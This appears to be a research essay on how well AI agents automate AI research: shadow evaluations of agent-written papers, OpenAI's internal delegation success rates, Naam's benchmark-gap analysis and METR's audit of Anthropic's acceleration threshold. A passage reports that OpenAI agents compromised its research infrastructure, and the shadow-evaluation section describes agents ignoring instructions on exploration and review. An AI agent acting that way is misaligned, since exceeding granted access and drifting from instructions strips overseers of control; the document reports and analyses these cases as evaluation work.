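The result depends heavily on what METR's staff wanted. An evaluation that another group would adopt could fail because METR had built a similar one or had other priorities at the time. It would help to know how often human researchers' proposals pass the same scoring, since experienced people discard most of their own ideas. There are also too few judgment tasks to fit a trend the way METR does for time horizons. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study, "and especially to quantify".

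An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion and relies less on taste. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when graders assessed their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite.

### Six days on an unpublished research question

The most detailed test of research judgment so far comes from CRUX, a project that runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task and researchers closely examine how it worked. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the project's first task was to develop and publish a mobile app, and it planned to move on to AI R&D.

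In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. They ask an agent to answer the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorized the findings or look them up, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

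Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, is about the personas language models take on and how to control them. The other, from a University of Toronto group, is about tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. It covers how to detect distribution shift, when new data differ from the data the model was given.

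The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 in model credit to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It also had graphics processors for experiments, its own computer and access to the open web. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

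The graders rejected both papers. The table gives their scores, along with some measurements that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

| | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1 to 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
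| Share of model credit spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| References, agent's paper and original | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

Both graders thought the choice of data and experiments was poorly motivated, saw little that was new and found the writing very hard to follow. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. A few minor findings also interested the graders. One was that training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned model did not make it misbehave more broadly, whereas training on harmful answers can have that effect.

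### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and budget, and drift away from instructions. The main problem was that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, took the failure as final and moved on to something weaker.

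The agent working on tabular models tried a few signals taken from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that all others would fail.

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and intended to compare three methods. The first gave some basic positive results, so the agent dropped the other two after five hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

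The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, which could have prompted a rethink. Instead, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers made clear that they had found little. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Both agents stopped with hours and more than half of their model credit left, though their own reviewer still rated the papers below the bar for acceptance. They also ignored instructions on how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

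The agents did far better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented graphics processors that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. They solved every software problem without human help except a bug in the scaffold. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. A search of the logs found no significant cheating, and the agents tended to abandon their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them.

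### How much two rejected papers can prove

Two papers are a small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four, and NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too. The low scores make the result more convincing than the number of failures alone. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI builds for its own models, and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original scaffold is unlikely to be the cause.

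The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been unfair to a different approach. Reviewers disagree a lot even about human papers. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. But differences in taste probably matter most for borderline papers, and the AI papers were not borderline.

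Anonymous review would avoid some of this bias, and AI-written papers have sometimes passed it. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, produced three manuscripts for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi, with human help on the manuscript, had been accepted at a leading language-processing conference. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and that a reviewer with a few hours may not notice that a finding is wrong. The objection is fair, since the same selective reporting can inflate benchmark scores.

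A larger set of shadow evaluations could work as a warning signal. With eight papers per model, a forecaster who raised the alarm at three or more acceptances would catch a rise in a model's success rate from 10% to 50% about 86% of the time. If the rate were still 10%, the forecaster would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. The model credit would cost at most $24,000. The main constraint is the supply of experts, since each needs an unpublished paper on the question and days to spare for the review.

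The result also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since these runs, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with some of them.

### Whether AI graders could make judgment checkable

Research that now requires human judgment to evaluate could become checkable. If an AI grader could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as an RL reward to train models on research as they now train them on code. Kirgis and colleagues saw some sign of this, since the AI reviews raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. But the AI reviewers mostly failed to rank the criticisms by importance. They listed fatal flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike.

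Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize quality or reject everything. METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments suggests that AI graders are not yet good enough. A model trained on such a grader's verdicts would learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, an example of Goodhart's law. AI graders do better on narrower questions, such as whether a PaperBench replication meets a specific requirement that people wrote in advance.

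Better AI graders would also weaken expert-judged tests as warnings. Developers can't easily train toward such tests now, because every grade takes an expert hours or days. Once a model can grade the work, developers can train models on judged tasks as easily as on Kaggle problems, and a rise in judged scores will be open to the same doubts as a rise in MLE-bench scores.

### Inflated scores or a missing skill

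Benchmark scores could exceed research ability because the scores are inflated, or because models are skilled at checkable work but lack judgment, which the benchmarks never measured. Either way, models would do poorly on expert-judged tasks, so poor results alone can't show which explanation is right. Comparing two models has the same problem. If they tied on a capability index but experts clearly preferred one model's research, the other's score might be more inflated, or that model might be worse at something the index doesn't measure, such as writing a clear analysis. Checkable work in unfamiliar settings is a better test, because scores should fall there if they are inflated but not if the skill is real.

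The evidence mostly suggests that the agents have real skill. In the shadow evaluations, they did the engineering for two original research projects without being given a metric, a submission format or a starting program. That is a much bigger change of setting than moving from one Kaggle competition to another. Results on METR's longer tasks followed the trend, and people working with a newer model finished a real optimization task sooner.

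One sign of inflation is that Epoch AI saw no acceleration on WeirdML, where models must solve problems without external tools, while progress on other benchmarks sped up. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on solving problems without tools, but it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to be sure. If that explanation is right, part of the acceleration on other benchmarks depends on the format that developers train on, even for work a program can check.

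The skill seems real, so it would be wrong to call it benchmark-specific. But forecasters would probably make a larger error by assuming that skill at checkable work extends to research as a whole. Toner and colleagues' two upper levels, having ideas and setting the direction of research, depend heavily on judgment, and a rising time horizon is weak evidence of progress on either.

How much this delays a takeoff depends on what share of AI R&D is checkable work, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. AI agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones, which are both real research problems with a clear metric. If most progress comes from problems like these, a model with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal, and the poor results on judged tasks would be falsely reassuring.

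If judgment is the bottleneck, warnings based on benchmark scores will come too early. At the current pace, a horizon of one working week would grow to a working month in about two doublings, or seven to eight months. A developer that had promised to act at a one-month horizon would then have to act even if its models still gave up on their best ideas after five hours. How early the warning comes depends on how fast judgment improves. The only available trend is METR's, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year. That is too coarse to extrapolate, but it doesn't suggest that judgment has stalled.

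## Records of real research work inside developers

Expert-judged tests can show where agents fail, but they are too few to show how often agents succeed at the ordinary work of an AI company. The companies can measure this directly because their staff hand work to agents every day. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published some results. Their agents did far worse on delegated research tasks than benchmark scores would suggest for tasks of the same length. The size, cause and direction of that gap are in dispute.

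### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) covers coding agents used by the company's research organization, which includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each delegated task had succeeded, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and grouped the rest by the estimated time they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups.

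Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, since results are hardest to verify on tasks that call for judgment. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

The help also matters for interpreting the September report's claim that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still seldom finish half a day's work alone. OpenAI announced the goal in advance and used its own measurements to decide that it had met it, and this puts some of the same pressure on its internal figures as on a public benchmark.

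A second OpenAI report, published on 18 November and subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

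OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these figures don't extend the curves in the September report.

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of inference coding tasks. That probably overstates the failures, because agents may have completed some of those tasks after a person stepped in.

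Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September and from a little over $600 in mid-August. Part of the rise may come from switching to more expensive models. Average running time reached 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which notes that running time is a weak indicator of the quality of the work.

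Grendel1209 (2026), responding to the November report in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while agent use and lines of code rose sharply. OpenAI had warned in September that computing power might become a bottleneck. If it has, agents could become much better at writing experiments without researchers running many more of them.

### The effect of changing delegation

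Benchmark tasks stay the same from one model to the next, but OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate, and their choices change. The September report found that they were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. In November, OpenAI again cautioned that the rise in success rates does not separate a change in capability from other factors.

The change could bias the figures in either direction. Suppose that some two-to-four-hour tasks are routine and others are hard. The table shows two invented histories that both produce OpenAI's measured rise from 23% to 46%.

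| | March | October, if staff delegate harder work | October, if staff delegate easier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine share of delegated tasks | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| Success on routine tasks | 30% | 70% | 48% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Measured success | 23% | 46% | 46% |
| Success on March's mix of tasks | 23% | 56% | 41% |

The middle column shows a case where the agents improved more than the measured rate suggests, and the last column shows one where part of the rise came from researchers learning which tasks to give them. OpenAI's finding about harder tasks supports the first possibility, and The Rundown AI raises the second. Both could be true. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in how clear they are or how much background they require.

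The tasks that staff keep for themselves also matter. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI R&D, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal share. Agents may still have played a part in planning, since a plan takes fewer words than a program. But the success rates mostly concern work that people had already chosen and defined, so they provide little evidence about the upper levels of research that Toner and colleagues describe.

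In interviews reported by The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers criticized their agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Success rates for delegated tasks would reflect almost nothing of a contribution like this.

Holding the task fixed, as METR did in its pilot with the fine-tuning script, solves the problem of changing delegation, but one task covers very little of research. A developer could cover more by saving a few hundred delegated tasks and running every new model on them. Those tasks would form a private benchmark, so the developer would need to keep them and their close variants out of training.

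### How Naam gets a gap of 33 to 41 times

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 21 November 2026) compares the companies' internal records with METR-style time horizons. Its figures for Google come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, updated on 13 October according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, had already argued against an imminent takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

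Naam converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon METR would be expected to find. This kind of conversion relies on the two measures having risen together in the past. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If METR's horizons double every four months, or three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points of ECI.

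The conversion is sensitive to that rate. At four months per doubling, a model that scores ten points above the last one METR could measure well would have a horizon 4.4 times as long. At METR's long-run rate of seven months, its horizon would be only 2.3 times as long. The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 4.7 points wide, so the horizons estimated from its two ends differ by a factor of two.

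Naam then compares the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success with the length of delegated task that a company's agents complete 80% of the time. When he matches the models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam also gives a larger pair of ratios, based on his estimate that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. If he used the same internal figures for the matched comparison, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours. The matched ratios are the better guide to inflation, since the larger ones partly reflect differences between models.

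An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is roughly consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to the two October rates with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This curve is much flatter than METR's own, with an 80% horizon about an eighth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth.

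The choice of 80% therefore enlarges the gap. A matched benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 33 hours at 50%, which is about 15 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. That gap is still very large, but less than half the one Naam emphasizes. Which success rate matters depends on how people use the agents. An agent that works unsupervised needs high reliability, while a researcher who can quickly check the result may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time.

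### Whether the gap is widening

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The slower growth matters more to a forecaster than the ratio itself, because the benchmark trend would still have the correct slope if the ratio were constant.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough test over a longer period. The table applies the same fit to both months.

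| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Internal horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| Benchmark horizon, if it doubles every four months | – | – | 3.4 times |

At 80% success, the gap grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, which supports Naam, but at 50% it grew by a factor of only 1.3. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run trend of doubling every seven months. So on this measure, OpenAI's internal records show much of the recent acceleration that the benchmarks show.

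The 50% result is also more reliable than the 80% result because it is close to the data, while the 80% horizon is far below the two-hour tasks where the fit starts. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only six minutes. Success rates on shorter tasks would make the 80% figure more reliable, but Naam's estimate of 12 minutes is at least in the same range.

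On 20 July, partway through the June to October period, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Agents without access to a tool or machine are more likely to need a person's help, so the restrictions may have held down the unassisted success rate for reasons unrelated to ability. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend.

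The evidence therefore supports a modest widening at 50% success and probably a larger one at 80%. Either could be due to a change in the tasks researchers delegated. If those tasks were vaguer in October than in March, success rates would fall at every task length, and 80% would be especially hard to reach.

### Objections to the comparison

The first of three criticisms Naam addresses in an addendum is that the ECI may be a poor yardstick. Most of its benchmarks don't test long projects, and a conversion based on past models may fail for the newest ones. Naam's estimate can be checked against METR's November update, which used longer tasks and put the best models at about 40 hours. His estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% would correspond to about 130 hours at 50% if the old ratio of one to five still held. That is more than three times METR's result, even though his estimate is for a date two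 months earlier.

This objection seems right about the larger ratios. If METR's working week replaced the index-based estimate, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours, and the gap to OpenAI's 12 minutes would fall from 133 times to about 40. But the objection barely affects the matched ratios, because the six to seven hours they use is already close to what METR's direct measurement implies. So using the ECI doesn't explain most of the gap.

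Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so figures from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do inside a company. Naam writes that he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he urges it to do so. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the larger ratios, which may compare one company's staff records with another company's best model, but it can't explain the matched ratios. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, but that share covers work done under supervision and can't be converted into a success rate.

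The remaining criticism is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers check that their tasks have solutions, and METR's task lengths come mostly from people who succeeded. But a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a method work that can't. The classifier may count such a task as a failure. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible and counted as failures, no agent could reach 80% success at any length.

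If even a tenth of the tasks in both months were impossible, the fitted 50% horizon on the rest would have grown from 1 hour in March to 3 hours in October, and the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 26. That tripling of the 50% horizon is close to the 3.4-fold growth expected from the benchmark trend, so most of the widening of the gap at that level would disappear. At 80%, the October gap would shrink by more than a third but would still be well over tenfold.

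Naam's broader reply is that real work is messy and that forecasts of automated research have to allow for this. This is partly right, since researchers do spend time on attempts that fail, but they would also fail at the impossible tasks. To show how far agents fall short of people, OpenAI would need to know how often its own staff succeed at the tasks they delegate, and it has published no such comparison.

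### Why a gap does not prove training to the test

Training toward benchmarks would produce a gap between benchmarks and practice, but so would other causes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, name three causes of the gap. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to measure progress over earlier models rather than performance against people. Most benchmarks include only work that is easy to grade. The third cause, and the only one that involves optimization pressure, is that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, as schools coach pupils for an exam.

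Hong and colleagues tested models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the points on the grading rubrics. The models had to gather context and use tools, much as a new employee would, which would make this work harder for them than a benchmark task even if nobody had ever trained a model on a benchmark.

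Vague instructions probably account for a good part of the gap inside companies. A benchmark's task description has to contain everything needed to succeed, because the designers want a failure to reflect the model's ability. A researcher might write one sentence and assume that the agent knows which dataset to use and what result would be surprising. A human colleague would ask about these details, but if an agent asks and gets an answer, that might be recorded as a human intervention, and the task would no longer count as an unassisted success.

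The two kinds of task length may also assume different workers. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and the background. If the estimates for delegated tasks assume someone with that knowledge, a task estimated at one hour would take a newcomer longer. If a newcomer needed two or three times as long, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 11-fold and 17-fold. This wouldn't affect the trend unless the difference between the workers changed over time.

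If gains are specific to a benchmark, agents should do poorly even on real work that closely resembles the training tasks. OpenAI's results on inference code come closest to showing this. Inference code has to run fast, like the code in some RE-Bench tasks, yet agents succeeded on their own far less often on it than on monitoring training runs.

There are ordinary explanations for that difference too. Serving code has to fit into large existing systems, and the tasks may be longer, which the figures by type of work don't control for. Staff may also delegate only the inference problems they find tedious or difficult. If OpenAI published success rates by type and length together, along with older models' results on the same tasks, outsiders could tell whether agents have improved less at real optimization work than at RE-Bench's version of it.

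## An audited case: the assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how often its agents succeed, but it has let an outside evaluator, METR, see more of its internal data. METR spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026, checking whether Anthropic's models were improving fast enough to cross a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The main public evidence was a capability index, so the case shows how a benchmark-based warning worked once a company's policy depended on it.

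### What replaced the saturated evaluations

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous automation by showing that its models did badly on automatically scored AI R&D tasks. That argument stopped working in early 2026, around the release of Claude Opus 4.6, because the models had become too good at the tasks. A post in *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic system card, the safety document released with a new model, in which all the AI R&D evaluations were close to saturation.

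Anthropic turned to other evidence. Heavy users' median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. wunan doubted this, because earlier METR research had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's February 2026 risk report relied on internal evaluation suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

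In May, METR (2026) judged that this evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could sway the answers. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Later figures had similar weaknesses. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold gain, as if everyone did four hours of work in each hour, was very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Neither survey answers nor lines of code measure how quickly the models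 themselves are improving, which is what the company's new threshold concerns.

### Twice the fastest earlier rate

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

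The acceleration factor in this rule is the current rate of progress divided by an earlier one, so the choice of earlier period matters as much as the current measurement. The policy uses the fastest sustained stretch as the earlier rate, which gives a lower factor than the average would. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as their average over an earlier period, and the fastest sustained part of that period was 20% faster than the average, the factor is about 1.6.

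Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic can reach it by expecting a doubling before any measurement confirms one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

### What Anthropic reported in August

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, Anthropic placed itself just short of the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not reached the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, links the lower confidence to the saturation of the company's best task-based evaluations.

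METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main differences. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company said the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

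Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is some defence. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. Readers of the public version could not have known that the company's estimate was so close to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this just over sixteen weeks after 15 July. At the pace METR estimated, that period brought more progress than half a year would have at the earlier rate.

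The August report also covered a model that outsiders could not examine at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that the company did not plan to release.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

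### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the full account. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

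The central measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same statistical method to a larger set of benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

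To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an outside commentary, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

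On this evidence alone, Anthropic's models are about as likely as not to have doubled their pace. If the uncertainty is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the factor exceeds 2 is about a third if the curve is centred on 1.9, and a little over half if it is centred on the middle of the interval.

The interval also understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models for the fit, as Brinsa explains. dprkay noticed that two internal models have the same dates as public ones and inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the two pairs provide less information than four unrelated models would.

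A larger source of uncertainty is the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When the best models solve nearly everything on an old benchmark, the index depends on an estimate of how many points separate that benchmark from the harder one that replaced it, and few models have informative scores on both. Under other assumptions about the distribution, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so saturation affected the replacement measure too.

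METR based its assessment on AECI and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

### Why the estimate falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations, with opposite implications for the warning. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. If so, its models were improving faster before October 2025 than AECI shows, and 1.9 would overstate the acceleration. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If so, the competitors' scores would exaggerate the industry's earlier progress, and 1.4 would understate the acceleration.

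A small difference in scores could produce the whole gap, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose Anthropic has the best model in March 2024 and again in October 2026, and its scores rise by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. If another developer's best model is 4 points ahead in October 2025, the best score from any developer rises faster than Anthropic's before that date and more slowly after it, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR's fit is more complicated, but a modest lead around the time the slope changes lowers the ratio there too.

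Those 4 points could be real ability, in which case Anthropic spent part of the following year catching up with a competitor, which is probably easier than extending the frontier. They could also come from heavier training on benchmark-like tasks, in which case the industry's earlier progress was slower than it looked. If half of the lead was real, the factor would be about 1.6. If AECI points are roughly equal to points on the public index, 4 points correspond to slightly less than one doubling of the time horizon. Such training could plausibly inflate a competitor's score by that much.

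Given how Anthropic builds AECI, it is reasonable to suspect competitors of tuning. Because the internal and public data overlap so little, other developers' models probably get their AECI scores mostly from public benchmarks, which their developers can train toward and whose solutions are most likely to have leaked. Claude models get much of their AECI scores from Anthropic's own tests.

There isn't much independent evidence that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Opus 4.6's sudden success on RE-Bench could have happened whether or not this is true. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned the same average score. That counts against the claim only if the two models also had about the same index score, because a less tuned model should do better on real work than a competitor with an equal benchmark score.

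The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short posts begun in 2024), offers a third explanation that fits the drop to 1.4 well. On the public ECI, progress at the industry's frontier sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also about twofold. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Nobody attributed the 2024 break to coding agents helping researchers, because agents were not good enough then.

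This explanation can produce a factor of 1.4 even if AI doesn't help with the research. Suppose the frontier advanced at a rate of 1 until September 2024 and at 2 from then until October 2025, which gives an average of about 1.7 from March 2024. If it then advances at 2.4, because Anthropic now leads and its models improve 20% faster than OpenAI's did, the factor is 1.4. nostalgebraist does find that Anthropic's rate is somewhat higher than OpenAI's, both before and after the breaks.

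METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and much of METR's evidence on that is not public. If nostalgebraist is right, the policy's second condition may fail even if the first holds. RL on automatically scored tasks is also the training most likely to produce benchmark-specific gains.

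### What benchmark targeting does to the ratio

The acceleration factor is a ratio of two rates, and training toward benchmarks can inflate either one, so such training does not always make the factor too high. The table starts from the measured rates of 15.3 and 29 points a year and subtracts hypothetical amounts of benchmark-specific gain from each.

| Benchmark-specific gain before October 2025 | Benchmark-specific gain after | Measured factor | Real factor |
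|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 points a year | 5 points a year | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| None | 5 points a year | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 points a year | None | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Targeting a benchmark with steady effort makes acceleration look smaller than it is, because it adds the same amount to the slower and faster rates of progress and so pulls their ratio toward 1. Shrinking effort understates acceleration even more, and only growing effort exaggerates it.

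Anthropic's effort probably grew. dprkay suspects that RL already takes so much of training compute that its share may never double again. If the share rose quickly in late 2025, the third row is the closest to what happened. But targeting is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. For it to do so, benchmark-specific gains would have to rise from nothing to almost 14 points a year, or nearly half of all recent growth. Gains that large should have caused performance to collapse on METR's new and longer tasks, but it did not.

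Using internal benchmarks protects AECI against some of this, because tasks that have never been on the internet are unlikely to be in the training data and competitors can't practise on them. But Anthropic's own staff can, and the company that writes the benchmarks also builds the training environments, chooses the scaffold and decides which version of a model to keep. An engineer who never trains a model on a benchmark task can still build hundreds of similar tasks if a colleague has described in a meeting what the model keeps getting wrong.

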